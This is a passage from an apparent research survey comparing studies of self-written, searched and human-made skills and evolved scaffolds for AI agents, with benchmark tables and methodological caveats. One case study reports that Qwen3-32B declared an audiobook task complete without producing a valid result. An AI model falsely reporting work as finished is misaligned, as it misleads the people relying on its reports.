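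With Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent used none of its own skills in 10 of 12 attempts. That can't explain the losses, because an agent that doesn't use its skills should do about as well as one that has none. Missing runs could account for 1 to 3 points at most. Much of the drop in those two rows therefore remains unexplained, and blaming all of it on bad advice would be a mistake.

Bek, Bok and Sun (2026), in *FinSkillBench*, found that self-written skills did no harm but brought no real benefit. They tested nine models on 12 kinds of investment task, such as building a portfolio or checking a fund against its rules. Their averages leave out one model that almost always ran out of turns.

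| Condition | Average score (0 to 1) | Median tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| No skills | 0.366 | 19,952 |
| Self-written skills | 0.371 | 40,034 |
| Human-made skills | 0.528 | 22,546 |

Having the agent write its own skills doubled token use and raised the score by 0.005, which is indistinguishable from zero. The test was hard because the agent had to write its skills, reload them and solve the task within 12 turns, and it never used them again. Skills that an agent could correct and reuse on later tasks might be worth the extra tokens.

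The human-made skills came with tested programs, including portfolio optimisers, that agents in the other two conditions didn't have, so the gain from these skills isn't due to the text alone. The skills made no difference on a task that mostly involves extracting figures from company filings, where such programs are of little use.

The programs may also explain why GPT-4.1 overtook the newer GPT-5.4 when both had human-made skills. GPT-4.1 rose from 0.330 to 0.735, while GPT-5.4 rose from 0.430 to 0.520. In a second scaffold, GPT-4.1 again beat GPT-5.4, but only by 0.699 to 0.660, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat both with 0.795. When a program does the calculation, the model mainly has to call it correctly, and a generally stronger model isn't always better at that.

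### When the agent has to find the right skill

SkillsBench gives each agent a few skills suited to its task. Liu and colleagues removed this advantage in stages on 84 of the tasks. In the final stage, agents had to search a collection of about 34,000 real skills from public repositories.

| What the agent had | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|
| Human-made skills, with orders to load them | 55.4 | 41.2 |
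| Human-made skills, free to load or ignore | 51.2 | 31.6 |
| Human-made skills mixed with distracting ones | 43.5 | 33.7 |
| Search of the collection, human-made skills included | 40.1 | 26.7 |
| Search of the collection, human-made skills excluded | 38.4 | 19.7 |
| No skills | 35.4 | 20.5 |

Claude's gain shrank from 20 points to 3. Qwen ended slightly below its score without skills, as did a third model, Kimi K2.5. Part of the loss came from agents not loading skills they already had, and part came from the search itself. The best search method put 65.5% of the relevant human-made skills among its top five results, compared with 47.0% when the system used the task description as its query.

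Qwen's apparent match with Claude was just as fragile. When told to load the right skills, Qwen scored 41.2%, ahead of Claude's 35.4% without any skills. When Qwen could choose for itself, it scored 31.6% and fell behind. So Qwen matched Claude without skills only when someone had both written skills for Qwen and made sure it read them.

Liu and colleagues then let the agent improve the skills it found. It attempted the task, judged its own result without seeing the tests, and rewrote the skills before starting again. Claude's score rose from 40.1% to 48.2% when the collection included the human-made skills. Without them, it fell from 38.4% to 37.9%. Liu and colleagues conclude that rewriting amplifies useful material but can't make up for its absence.

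Liu and colleagues also tried this on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has no purpose-made skills. Skills from the collection raised Claude's score from 57.7% to 61.4%, and rewriting them raised it to 65.5%. That is encouraging for general-purpose skills. However, the rewriting included a full practice attempt, and Liu and colleagues didn't test whether a second independent attempt would have helped as much.

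### Skills found by search

Since May 2026, automatic methods have begun to produce skills that beat human-made ones on SkillsBench. Unlike the self-written skills above, these skills come from attempting the task repeatedly and learning from the test results.

*SkillEvolver* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a training version of each task that differs from the test version in details such as the data format, the range of values or the type of bug. Four agents attempt the training version with different strategies. The evolver compares the successes with the failures and writes a skill, which a separate session checks for copied answers and other faults. Four new agents then use the skill, and the evolver corrects whatever misled them.

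With Claude Opus 4.6 on 83 tasks, the agent scored 29.9% without skills, 43.6% with human-made skills, 48.2% after one round of this process and 56.9% after two. The whole process cost $3.92 per task. As a control, Zhang and colleagues gave an automated version of skill-creator the same training material. It cost $6.97 per task and reached only 33.9%, which suggests that access to the training task wasn't enough and that the method of writing and correcting the skill mattered a great deal.

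Tao and colleagues went further in October 2026. Their optimiser improves skills by following a written procedure that is itself a skill, which they call a meta-skill. It first used the meta-skill to improve the meta-skill itself. They used GPT-6 Luna for both optimising and solving, with the same training and test versions as Zhang and colleagues.

| Skills used by GPT-6 Luna in Codex | Tasks solved |
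|---|---|
| Self-written | 42.9% |
| None | 45.5% |
| From skill-creator | 48.0% |
| From SkillEvolver | 54.5% |
| From Skill∞, before it improved its procedure | 55.9% |
| Human-made | 56.4% |
| From Skill∞ | 60.7% |

SkillEvolver scored slightly below the human-made skills here, so its earlier win may have depended on the model or the scaffold. Skill∞ still scored higher than human-made skills when Tao and colleagues switched the model to GPT-5.6 Luna (66.5% against 61.2%) and when they switched the scaffold to OpenCode (56.9% against 53.3%).

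The optimiser could try at most four versions of each skill, but it read an average of 8.7 million tokens per skill, 94% of them billed at the reduced rate for repeated text. Improving the procedure itself cost about as much as optimising eleven more skills.

The test versions were held out only in a limited sense, because each task got its own skill and the final score came from another version of that same task. The results therefore show that a skill can still work when the data or parameters change, but not that it helps with a new kind of task. One of the tasks used to improve the procedure, a 3D export, also appears to be among the 83 in the final test, although the optimiser learned a general rule from it for choosing between candidates.

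The optimiser had much richer feedback than the self-writing agents. It could read the training version's tests and reference solution. In its notes on the 3D export example, it traced both rules in the skill to the code that generates the correct answers. It had turned an existing solution into reusable instructions and a script, rather than discovering how to assign shapes to groups or which coordinates to use. That is useful work, but it needs a solved example to start from. The people who wrote the human-made skills, by contrast, were supposed to write them independently of the benchmark.

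Skill∞'s lead of 4.3 points is between three and four tasks out of 83. Skill∞ did far better than human-made skills on the five mathematics tasks (92.0% against 40.0%) and on media production (84.4% against 68.9%), but worse in cybersecurity, natural science and finance. On 19 tasks that the agent never solved with human-made skills or without any, Skill∞ reached 30.5%. On the tasks where only human-made skills had worked reasonably well, it reached 29.2%, against their 58.5%. Selecting both groups by how human-made skills performed exaggerates the contrast, but people and search do seem to supply partly different knowledge. Tao and colleagues began every search from a generic template, so they did not test how far a search could get by starting from a specialist's skill.

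A less intensive approach produced a smaller gain. In *MUSE-Autoskill*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) built an agent that writes skills as it works, tests their code and repairs what fails. On 75 SkillsBench tasks with GPT-5.5, it scored 47.0% without skills, 53.4% with its own and 59.7% with human-made ones, so its own skills produced about half the gain of human-made ones. Its own skills outperformed human-made ones, by 85.2% to 81.2%, only on the tasks they successfully covered, a subset that favours them.

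### Training a model to manage the skills

The search systems use an ordinary language model to write and revise the skills. *SkillOS* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a small curator model for this, based on Qwen3-8B. The curator reads each finished attempt and adds, revises or deletes skills in a shared library. The solving model's weights stay fixed.

Training a curator is difficult because a skill's value becomes clear only in later tasks. Ouyang and colleagues therefore grouped related tasks into sequences, started each sequence with an empty library, and rewarded the curator for the solver's success on the tasks after the first. They gave equal weight to a reward for valid edits, and much less weight to rewards for useful content and brevity. When they grouped tasks at random instead, success on the household tasks in ALFWorld fell from 61.2% to 57.3%.

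They compared this curator with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a frontier model from 2025, in the same role. The table shows the share of ALFWorld tasks solved.

| Solving model | No skills | Gemini 2.5 Pro as curator | Trained 8B curator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 47.9 | 50.7 | 61.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.5 | 63.6 | 68.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.4 | 79.3 | 80.2 |

The trained curator's advantage is large with the smallest solver but within the noise with the largest. Even before training, the 8B curator scored 53.1% with the smallest solver, slightly above Gemini. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that a frontier model writes skills that a small model can't use well. In Evo-Bench, by contrast, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a much better scaffold than a weaker evolver did. A curator's ability to write skills the solver can follow may matter as much as its ability to do the task.

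As an alternative to training a model, the trained curator still requires considerable compute, since training it for ALFWorld took about three days on 16 H100 processors. It also works with solvers that weren't used in its training, so one curator can serve several models. Qwen3-8B with the curator scores 6.7 points higher than Qwen3-32B without it. When both models use it, Qwen3-32B leads by 7.4 points, slightly more than its 6.6-point lead when neither has any skills.

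## Which models gain most from evolved procedures

The trained curator in SkillOS added 13 to 14 points on ALFWorld for all three models that solved the tasks, from Qwen3-8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gains are rarely this even across models, and evolved procedures narrow the gap between two models only if the weaker one gains more.

### Changing the evolver and the solver separately

When a weak model gains little from an evolved scaffold, either the advice was bad or the model couldn't use good advice. Lin and colleagues, who ran the flink-query comparison, separated these explanations by varying the solving model and the evolver independently. Three Claude models, GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3-32B solved tasks from SWE-bench Verified, MCP-Atlas and SkillsBench. These six and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B served as evolvers. Every solver-evolver pair started with the same scaffold and worked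 through the same tasks. On SkillsBench, the human-made skills that come with the benchmark were left out, so agents started with none.

Lin and colleagues scored each task before the evolver saw it, so the agent had no evolved skills for the first batch. The reported gains may therefore understate what the finished scaffold can do.

To compare evolvers, Lin and colleagues paired all seven with Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3-235B and averaged the three gains.

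| Benchmark | Smallest average gain (evolver) | Largest average gain (evolver) |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 5.9 (GPT-OSS-120B) | 8.2 (Qwen3-235B) |
| MCP-Atlas | 0.6 (Qwen3-235B) | 3.6 (Opus 4.6) |
| SkillsBench | 0.7 (Qwen3-32B) | 3.8 (Qwen3.5-9B) |

The best and worst evolvers differ by at most 3.1 points, and Qwen3-235B ranks first on one benchmark and last on another. Lin and colleagues advise teams to spend their money on the solving model and use a cheaper evolver.

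Individual results vary more than the averages. On SkillsBench, Sonnet scored 24.4% without evolution, 31.4% with skills from Qwen3.5-9B and 22.1% with skills from each of three other evolvers. The 9.3-point range is eight of 86 tasks, so some of it could be luck. How much the choice of evolver matters may also depend on what the evolver is allowed to do. Here the evolvers mostly wrote short skills. In Evo-Bench, where each evolver had up to 48 hours to improve a scaffold, the choice of evolver changed the score by more than 10 points.

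### Gains by starting score

For each solving model, Lin and colleagues report the best gain from three evolvers (Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3-235B). The last two columns, calculated from the paper's SWE-bench Verified scores, give the average gain over the three evolvers and the best gain in log-odds.

| Solving model | Starting score | Best gain | Average gain | Best gain, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
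| Qwen3-32B | 3.6 | 4.4 | 4.3 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.7 | 19.3 | 17.9 | 0.94 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.2 | 15.8 | 12.7 | 0.71 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0 | 2.4 | 0.3 | 0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2 | 2.8 | 2.7 | 0.15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.2 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 0.14 |

Taking the best of three results favours lucky runs. Haiku's 2.4-point gain came from one evolver, while the other two slightly lowered its score.

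Lin and colleagues conclude that mid-strength models gain most, and that both weak and strong models gain little. Measured in log-odds, strong models do gain little, but the weak model, Qwen3-32B, improved about as much as the two middle models, going from 18 of the 500 tasks solved to 40. Its small gain in percentage points is largely a floor effect. However, an agent that solves 8% of its tasks is still of little practical use.

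The Claude models gained little on either scale. They may already have learned in training the habits that the evolved skills describe, or most of the tasks they still failed may have been too hard for any short written procedure to help.

On the other two benchmarks, a model's starting score poorly predicts how much it gains. On SkillsBench, Haiku started at 5.8% and gained 15.1 points, while Qwen3-235B started at 4.7% and gained 1.1 points, or one task. On MCP-Atlas, GPT-OSS-120B gained 7.0 points, Qwen3-32B gained 1.0, and the other four models gained between 3.2 and 4.3.

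### What the gains mean for substitution

The same results can serve as one-sided and two-sided comparisons. Each cell gives the score without evolution and the best score with it.

| Benchmark | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Sonnet 4.6: 73.2, 76.0 | Opus 4.6: 74.2, 76.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Qwen3-235B: 20.7, 40.0 | Haiku 4.5: 66.0, 68.4 |
| MCP-Atlas | GPT-OSS-120B: 28.0, 35.0 | Haiku 4.5: 42.4, 46.0 |
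| SkillsBench | Haiku 4.5: 5.8, 20.9 | Sonnet 4.6: 24.4, 27.9 |

Sonnet with evolved skills beats Opus without them on SWE-bench Verified, but it does not beat Opus with them. The win means little because the two models were only one point apart without the skills. Qwen3-235B made the largest gain in the study, closing 43% of its gap to Haiku, but still finished 26 points below Haiku's starting score.

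Haiku came closest to replacing a clearly stronger model. On SkillsBench, evolved skills closed 81% of its gap to Sonnet. When both models had evolved skills, Sonnet's lead shrank from 18.6 points to 7.0.

Qwen3-235B was the weakest of the three models that Lin and colleagues paired with every evolver. Even with its best evolver, it trailed Opus with its worst by 35.2 points on SWE-bench Verified, 32.3 on MCP-Atlas and 18.6 on SkillsBench. A better evolver can't close gaps of this size when the largest gain for any solving model is 19.3 points.

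### Skills that go unread or unfinished

To find out why weak models gain so little, Lin and colleagues counted how often each model loaded at least one skill in its SkillsBench attempts. A language model then turned each loaded skill into a checklist and judged whether the agent had followed it, without being told which model the agent used. The last column multiplies the two rates.

| Solving model | Loaded a skill | Followed it once loaded | Loaded and followed |
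|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 25% | 14% | 4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45% | 44% | 20% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79% | 60% | 48% |
| Qwen3-235B | 96% | 35% | 34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96% | 73% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 96% | 76% | 72% |

In one of the two case studies, a task that uses the 3D graphics library Three.js, Qwen3-32B selected the right skill on its first turn but failed to load it. It put the load request in the same message as its analysis and plan, and the scaffold accepted only messages with a single element. The scaffold rejected the message, so the model continued without the skill's instructions.

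In the other case, Qwen3-32B loaded the skill but failed to follow it. The task was to turn an essay into an audiobook, and the skill listed several ways of producing speech, to try in order until one worked. The model tried the first, which failed because a file was missing, and never tried the others. By turn 10 it had declared the task complete without producing a valid audiobook.

Weak models also followed a skill less closely as an attempt went on. On a scale from 0 to 1, Qwen3-32B's adherence averaged 0.52 just after it loaded a skill, 0.22 midway through and 0.13 on the final turn. GPT-OSS-120B's fell from 0.67 to 0.43, while Opus 4.6's fell only from 0.89 to 0.80.

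These measurements are good evidence that weak models handle skills badly, but they explain the gains less well. On SkillsBench, where Lin and colleagues measured the failures, Qwen3-32B gained 5.8 points, the same as Opus. Qwen3-235B loaded skills almost every time and gained the least. Adherence also partly measures ability, because an agent that can't get the second step to work can't go on to follow the third.

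Advice from a stronger model can fail in a similar way. *Harnesses pay where models vary* (2026), a blog post written by an AI agent called Foma, describes an Anthropic experiment in which a 9-billion-parameter model could consult Claude Opus 4.8 while setting up software to run language models. Access to the adviser brought no significant improvement, even after training meant to teach the small model to use it. Anthropic attributed this to small models' inability to choose useful questions.

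### Where the weakest model gained most

*HarnessX* (Chen, Lu, Zhao and colleagues, June 2026) reports almost the opposite, with the weakest of its three solving models consistently gaining most. The evolver, Claude Opus 4.6, could change prompts, tools, settings and program code over up to 15 rounds. Fixed checks rejected any change that broke a task the agent had already solved. The table shows each model's score with a competent hand-built scaffold and its highest score in any later round. τ³-Bench tests customer-service conversations in which the agent must obey a company's policy.

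| Benchmark | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 53.0 → 97.0 | 76.9 → 97.8 | 83.6 → 94.8 |
| GAIA | 20.3 → 37.4 | 73.8 → 73.8 | 73.8 → 83.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified (55 tasks) | 23.6 → 41.8 | 45.5 → 63.6 | 76.4 → 87.3 |
| WebShop | 36.0 → 49.0 | 55.0 → 73.0 | 60.0 → 76.0 |
| τ³-Bench | 93.5 → 94.6 | 76.2 → 90.7 | 89.6 → 95.0 |

Qwen3.5-9B gained an average of 18.7 points, GPT-5.4 gained 14.3 and Sonnet gained 10.6. Most of Qwen's advantage comes from ALFWorld. Without that benchmark, the average gains are 12.4 for Qwen, 12.7 for GPT-5.4 and 10.5 for Sonnet. Qwen gained least on WebShop, where it started lowest, and tied with GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench Verified, so it is too strong to say that Qwen consistently gains the most.

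The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they use "weak" for different models. In *HarnessX*, Qwen3.5-9B started at 23.6% on SWE-bench Verified and gained 18.2 points. The two models that Lin and colleagues call middling started at 20.7% and 26.2% and gained 19.3 and 15.8 points. The tasks and scoring differ, so the close match is partly luck, but *HarnessX* had no solving model that started as low on this benchmark as Qwen3-32B, which started at 3.6%. Both sets of results fit the idea that a model gains most when it fails many tasks that it could nearly do.

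*HarnessX* also uses lenient scoring. A task counts as solved if either of two attempts succeeds, the evolver worked on the same tasks used for scoring, and the reported score comes from the best round even if later rounds were worse. GPT-5.4 peaked at 73.8% on GAIA but fell to 49.5% by the last round. For Qwen3.5-9B on SWE-bench Verified, *HarnessX* reports an 18.2-point gain in its main results, but in an appendix it describes the changes as noise and reports no lasting gain.

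A model can also gain nothing because of the search, not the model itself. GPT-5.4 gained nothing on GAIA because changes that helped with some questions hurt on others. When *HarnessX* let the evolver keep several versions of the scaffold and sent each question to the version with the best record on similar questions, GPT-5.4 reached 87.4%, 13.6 points above its starting score. This score was again measured on the questions used for the search.

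When all three models used their own evolved scaffolds on ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B, the smaller model, completed three more of the 134 tasks than Sonnet and one fewer than GPT-5.4. All three scored close to the maximum, and the tasks are very repetitive. On GAIA, SWE-bench Verified and WebShop, Qwen with an evolved scaffold scored lower than both stronger models without one.

### Rules to follow and code that runs by itself

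The evolvers in the two studies could edit different things. On SkillsBench, Lin and colleagues' evolvers could edit only written skills, so they could not fix the message format that kept Qwen3-32B from loading a skill. A few lines of code to extract the request from the longer message would have fixed the problem.

The *HarnessX* evolver wrote code of this kind for ALFWorld, where Qwen3.5-9B sometimes put an action in its reasoning text without issuing it as a command. The evolver added a program that intercepted the text and issued the missing command. The evolver also had to predict which tasks each change would fix. With Qwen, 84% of these predictions came true for changes to code and 71% for changes to settings. With Sonnet, 49% came true for changes to prompts and 14% for changes to code, although the 14% is one task out of seven.

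Shah and Kathrotia argue that when a small model loses track of its work or keeps repeating a failed command, giving it another rule often makes things worse, while code that handles the problem for the model reliably helps.

The comparison of rules and code used 40 held-out bug reports, 20 each from the Python projects SymPy and Django. All the scaffolds evolved from the same 142-line program, which allowed 12 turns and never shortened the history. The search used failures by Gemini 3.8 Flash, and the stronger Gemini 4 Argon then ran the finished scaffolds unchanged.

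| Scaffold | Solved by Gemini 3.8 Flash | Solved by Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Starting program | 2 | 4 |
| With a file of learned rules | 1 | 6 |
| With all the code rewritten at once | 17 | 12 |
| With code revised one part at a time and tested | 16 | 15 |

The first rule in the file prohibited finishing with an empty or untested patch. Flash did this more often with the file (30% of Django attempts) than without it (15%). The tested code prevents an attempt from ending until the patch contains a change, compiles and has been through a test run. With this code, none of Flash's Django attempts ended unverified.

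The models' responses to the rules differed by only a few tasks, which could easily be chance. The gain from code is much too large to be chance, but both models benefited. Besides enforcing the rule, the code shortened old output, which the starting program had let pile up until Flash spent most of its turns rereading files. This cut Flash's token use per task from 114,800 to 46,700. Three attempts per task with the starting program solved no more tasks than one attempt did, because the context filled up in the same way each time. The experiment shows that code can repair failures that a rule didn't, but not that weak models need code more than strong ones do.

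Other results further limit this explanation. The large gains that Lin and colleagues found for Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B on SWE-bench Verified came entirely from written skills, so middling models can benefit from text. On WebShop, prompt changes worked as predicted about as often for Qwen3.5-9B as for the stronger models. On SWE-bench Verified, only 6% of the evolver's predictions about code changes came true for Qwen3.5-9B, barely more than for prompt changes. Across all three models, most failures on that benchmark were fixes that covered only part of the problem (62%) or mistaken diagnoses (19%), and checks on the message format or the turn limit don't supply the missing diagnosis.

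*HarnessX* calls this limit a scaffolding ceiling. Also training Qwen3.5-9B on the attempts it had made during the search raised its best score from 37.4% to 41.7% on GAIA and from 49.0% to 54.0% on WebShop. Training could therefore supply some of what the model lacked after scaffold evolution had stopped helping.

Code also enforces bad decisions as reliably as good ones. *Freehand*, a paper from December 2026, argues that preset workflows and limits help weaker models but hold back stronger ones. Alfred and Bob (2026), in *The harness that decides least wins*, ran a small test of this with Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5. They compared a fixed scaffold, with a set workflow and a 20-second limit on commands, with a free one that let the model choose its own workflow and time limit. Both models passed seven ordinary tasks every time with either scaffold. The eighth task needed a 35-second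 build, and one of four attempts passed with the fixed scaffold, compared with all four with the free one. Haiku got no benefit from the extra structure, but the seven ordinary tasks couldn't have shown one because it already passed them every time without it.

### What strong models lose in a plain scaffold

Taking a scaffold away is another way to measure what it was worth. The business-software company Ramp ran coding agents in their makers' own scaffolds and in a generic one that offers only a command line. micjm (2026), in *Smart models probably don't need their own harness*, compared the differences with each model's score on an intelligence index published by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. These are the three models that lost most in the generic scaffold and the three that lost least:

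| Model | Intelligence index | Own scaffold | Generic scaffold | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 52.4 | 42.6 | −9.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 42 | 70.4 | 60.6 | −9.8 |
| Grok 4.7 | 35 | 64.4 | 55.4 | −9.0 |
| Muse Wonder | 41 | 58.6 | 57.8 | −0.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 62 | 73.4 | 73.0 | −0.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 | 67.8 | 71.2 | +3.4 |

Across 13 models, those with higher index scores tended to lose less. The trend is borderline significant (p = 0.051) and accounts for about 30% of the variation in losses. Strength clearly isn't the only influence, since GPT-6.1 Terra and Muse Wonder have nearly the same index score, yet Terra lost 9.8 points and Muse Wonder lost 0.8. Terra may, for example, depend on features of OpenAI's scaffold that were part of its training. The smaller changes may also just be run-to-run noise, since Liu and Han found that rerunning an agent on hard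 coding tasks changed as many outcomes as swapping its scaffold.

Changing the scaffold reversed one ranking. GPT-6.1 Terra beat Opus 5.5 by 2.6 points when each used its maker's scaffold, but trailed by 10.6 when both used the generic one. The makers' scaffolds are mostly the work of engineers, so these results concern the value of a good scaffold in general, not one that evolved from experience.

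The software developer Naresh Jain looked at cost as well as success in *Are Harnesses Worth the Cost?* (2026). *Harnesses pay where models vary* summarises the results. Agents had to build a web service that takes customer requests, passes them to an ordering system and handles many possible failures. Half of the runs had an extra scaffold containing precise specifications, worked examples of the failure cases and a skill for checking the service against them. Whether a run passed depended on a separate set of 178 tests that the agents never saw.

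| Model | Passed without the scaffold | Passed with it | Cost per attempt without | Cost per attempt with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 3 of 10 | 10 of 10 | – | $0.27 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | $0.41 | $2.68 |

GPT-6 Sol, the stronger model, had no failures for the scaffold to prevent, and the scaffold multiplied its token use by about 10.5 and nearly tripled its time. The scaffold might have helped Sol on a harder service. Luna's improvement is too large to attribute to chance (p ≈ 0.003), and Luna with the scaffold cost a third less than Sol without it. On this one task, a cheaper model with a better scaffold fully replaced a stronger one, even when the stronger one also had the scaffold.

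Luna was close to succeeding from the start. Its rejected runs passed 94.8% of the functional checks and failed on details, such as returning the wrong status code after a timeout or reading a setting under the wrong name. Jain concludes that the scaffold made Luna reliable at something it could already do. The experiment tested the specifications and the checks only together, so it can't show whether Luna needed the specifications, the checks or both.

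It also leaves open whether retries would have been cheaper. Luna passed 3 runs in 10 without the scaffold, so it would need an average of 3.3 attempts for one pass. The scaffold therefore saves money over retrying only if it multiplies the cost of an attempt by less than 3.3, and for Sol it multiplied the cost by 6.6. Retrying works only if the team's acceptance tests are good enough to identify the run that passed.

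## Whether the gain carries over to a different or newer model

A team that has paid for an evolved scaffold will probably soon want to switch to a better or cheaper model. If the scaffold's notes, skills and code still help the new model, the team keeps the scaffold's gain and adds the new model's. Otherwise it has to pay for the search again. In the earlier break-even example, a $2,000 search paid for itself after 5,000 tasks, so a team that switched models after 3,000 and couldn't reuse the scaffold would lose $800.

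The most direct test is to evolve a scaffold with one model, freeze it, and give it unchanged to models that took no part.

### One memory package, ten models

Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* with Recuris, a system that adds a memory package to an existing agent. The package contains written skills, a checklist of the user's requests, rules for when to show a skill, and checks that mark a goal as done only when a tool's output confirms it. When the agent drafts a call that would change the database, the scaffold holds the call back, shows the model the skill for that tool and lets it draft the call again.

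An evolver built on Claude Code revised each package based on the failures of a mid-sized model, Doubao-2.0-Pro. It read the records, decided which part of the package was at fault and edited it. The main benchmark was the retail half of τ²-Bench, a set of customer-service conversations in which an attempt succeeds only if the database ends up in the right state.

The evolver worked from failures on 16 of the 114 retail tasks, and another 12 were used to test its edits. On the other 86, Doubao scored 54.1% with an empty starting package and between 63.1% and 71.5% with eight of the nine evolved packages. It scored 57.9% with the ninth, whose contents the scaffold never used because of a fault. More evolution didn't always help, since one run reached 71.5% and then fell to 63.4% after a later round.

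Yu and colleagues then gave the retail package to nine other models. They did the same with packages for airline customer service and for SkillFlow, a benchmark of data and document work. SkillFlow has 20 families of tasks, and the tasks in each family follow the same procedure. Each cell gives the score without the package and then with it. The retail scores cover all 114 tasks, including the 28 used in the evolution.

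| Model | Retail | Airline | SkillFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-2.0-Pro (source) | 58.1 → 81.4 | 75.5 → 80.5 | 34.6 → 51.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.3 → 76.1 | 79.0 → 86.0 | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 72.4 → 87.9 | 89.5 → 90.5 | – |
| Granite-4.1-3B | 9.7 → 23.0 | 34.3 → 39.8 | 0.3 → 0.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50.6 → 60.8 | 54.8 → 59.3 | 7.8 → 10.4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 62.8 → 71.2 | 79.0 → 80.0 | 42.2 → 58.7 |
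| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 73.5 → 78.3 | 86.5 → 85.0 | – |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 77.6 → 79.6 | 75.5 → 78.4 | 15.1 → 18.4 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 68.0 → 68.3 | 75.3 → 79.0 | 6.0 → 7.1 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 78.2 → 78.5 | 80.3 → 81.5 | 35.3 → 48.8 |

On retail tasks, Doubao gained the most, 23.3 points, and Opus 5 had the highest final score. The last four models in the table gained too little to rule out chance. On airline tasks, only GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-OSS-20B improved by more than chance is likely to explain. There was nothing to transfer on Terminal-Bench 2.1, because none of the thirteen evolution runs produced an edit that passed the tests.

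If a team running Doubao with the retail package switches to Opus 5, its score rises from 81.4% to 87.9% with the package but falls 9 points, to 72.4%, without it. Opus 5 leads Doubao by 14.3 points when neither model has the package and by 6.5 points when both do.

The package may suit its source model best. Doubao and GPT-5.6 Sol started with almost the same retail score, but Doubao finished 5.3 points higher. Chance could explain a difference of that size.

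### Why two similar scores led to different gains

On the retail tasks, the starting score again predicted the gain poorly. Opus 5 started at 72.4% and gained 15.6 points, while Gemini 3.7 Flash started at 73.5% and gained 4.8 points.

Yu and colleagues explain the difference by the kind of mistake each model makes. Without the package, Doubao made no database change in 42% of the conversations that required one. With the package, the figure fell to 16%. In one of the conversations without the package, the customer confirmed a return and an exchange, but the agent carried out neither. A model that seldom makes this mistake benefits less from such a package. Counting how often Opus 5 and Gemini make it would be a good test of the explanation.

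On retail, the skills added little to the score. In a separate set of runs, Doubao scored 58.1% with no package, 60.1% with the skills alone, 82.0% with everything except the skills, and 83.6% with the full package. The gain came mostly from code that tracked unfinished requests. Such code may carry over to a new model more easily than advice does, because it doesn't depend on the model retrieving or recalling it.

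The SkillFlow package, by contrast, consists of written procedures added to the prompt. Its gains generally increased with model size, from zero for the 3-billion-parameter Granite model to 16.6 points for Qwen3.6-27B. The researchers chose each family's procedure using the same tasks they scored, so the results measure transfer to new models but not to new tasks.

Another weakness of the retail results is that each model also played the simulated customer. Without the package, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 19 points below Qwen3.5-9B, a far smaller model. Part of that gap may come from how GPT-5.6 Sol behaves as a customer, so the package may have fixed a problem that real customers wouldn't cause.

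### Notes written by another model

One model's notes can also harm another model's performance. *Learning on the Job*, by Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), summarises an earlier study, MemCollab, in which a model scored lower with another model's memory than with no memory. The proposed explanation is that notes contain shortcuts specific to the model that wrote them as well as knowledge of the task. MemCollab's remedy is to reduce the notes to what holds for both models.

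Tablan and colleagues swapped the rules that two models had written after failed tasks, and found that each model did better with the other's rules than with none. They used 97 banking tasks from τ-bench, in which the agent has to find the relevant policies among roughly 700 documents. Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5 each attempted every task four times. After a failure, the model received the correct sequence of actions and wrote a rule for next time. The researchers then froze both sets of rules and gave each model the other's.

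Mistral's success rate rose by 22.4 points when it used rules written by Sonnet. Sonnet's rose by 6.6 points when it used Mistral's rules, less than half the 14.9 points it gained from writing its own. The 14.9-point average includes Sonnet's first attempts, when it had no rules yet, which probably lowered it.

The rules' format may have helped prevent the harm that MemCollab found. Each rule had to name a situation and an action and copy the important values exactly, which leaves little room for its author's quirks. The test also made transfer easy, since the rules came from the same 97 tasks and often from their official solutions. The researchers work for the company that makes the memory system.

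### Habits that one model has and another lacks

*One Recipe, Many Harnesses*, by Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), helps to explain why a scaffold can suit one model and not another. They did not move scaffolds between models. Instead, they ran the same evolution procedure separately for three models and eight programming languages and compared the results. Each model acted as its own evolver and learned from 20 bug reports per language. These are the shares of held-out bugs fixed with the starting scaffold and the evolved one, for four of the languages:

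| Language | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 12.9 → 87.1 | 34.3 → 65.7 | 22.9 → 27.1 |
| Java | 2.9 → 82.9 | 24.3 → 54.3 | 22.9 → 28.6 |
| Go | 13.0 → 37.0 | 18.5 → 33.3 | 22.2 → 22.2 |
| Python | 75.0 → 73.2 | 73.2 → 66.1 | 67.9 → 67.9 |

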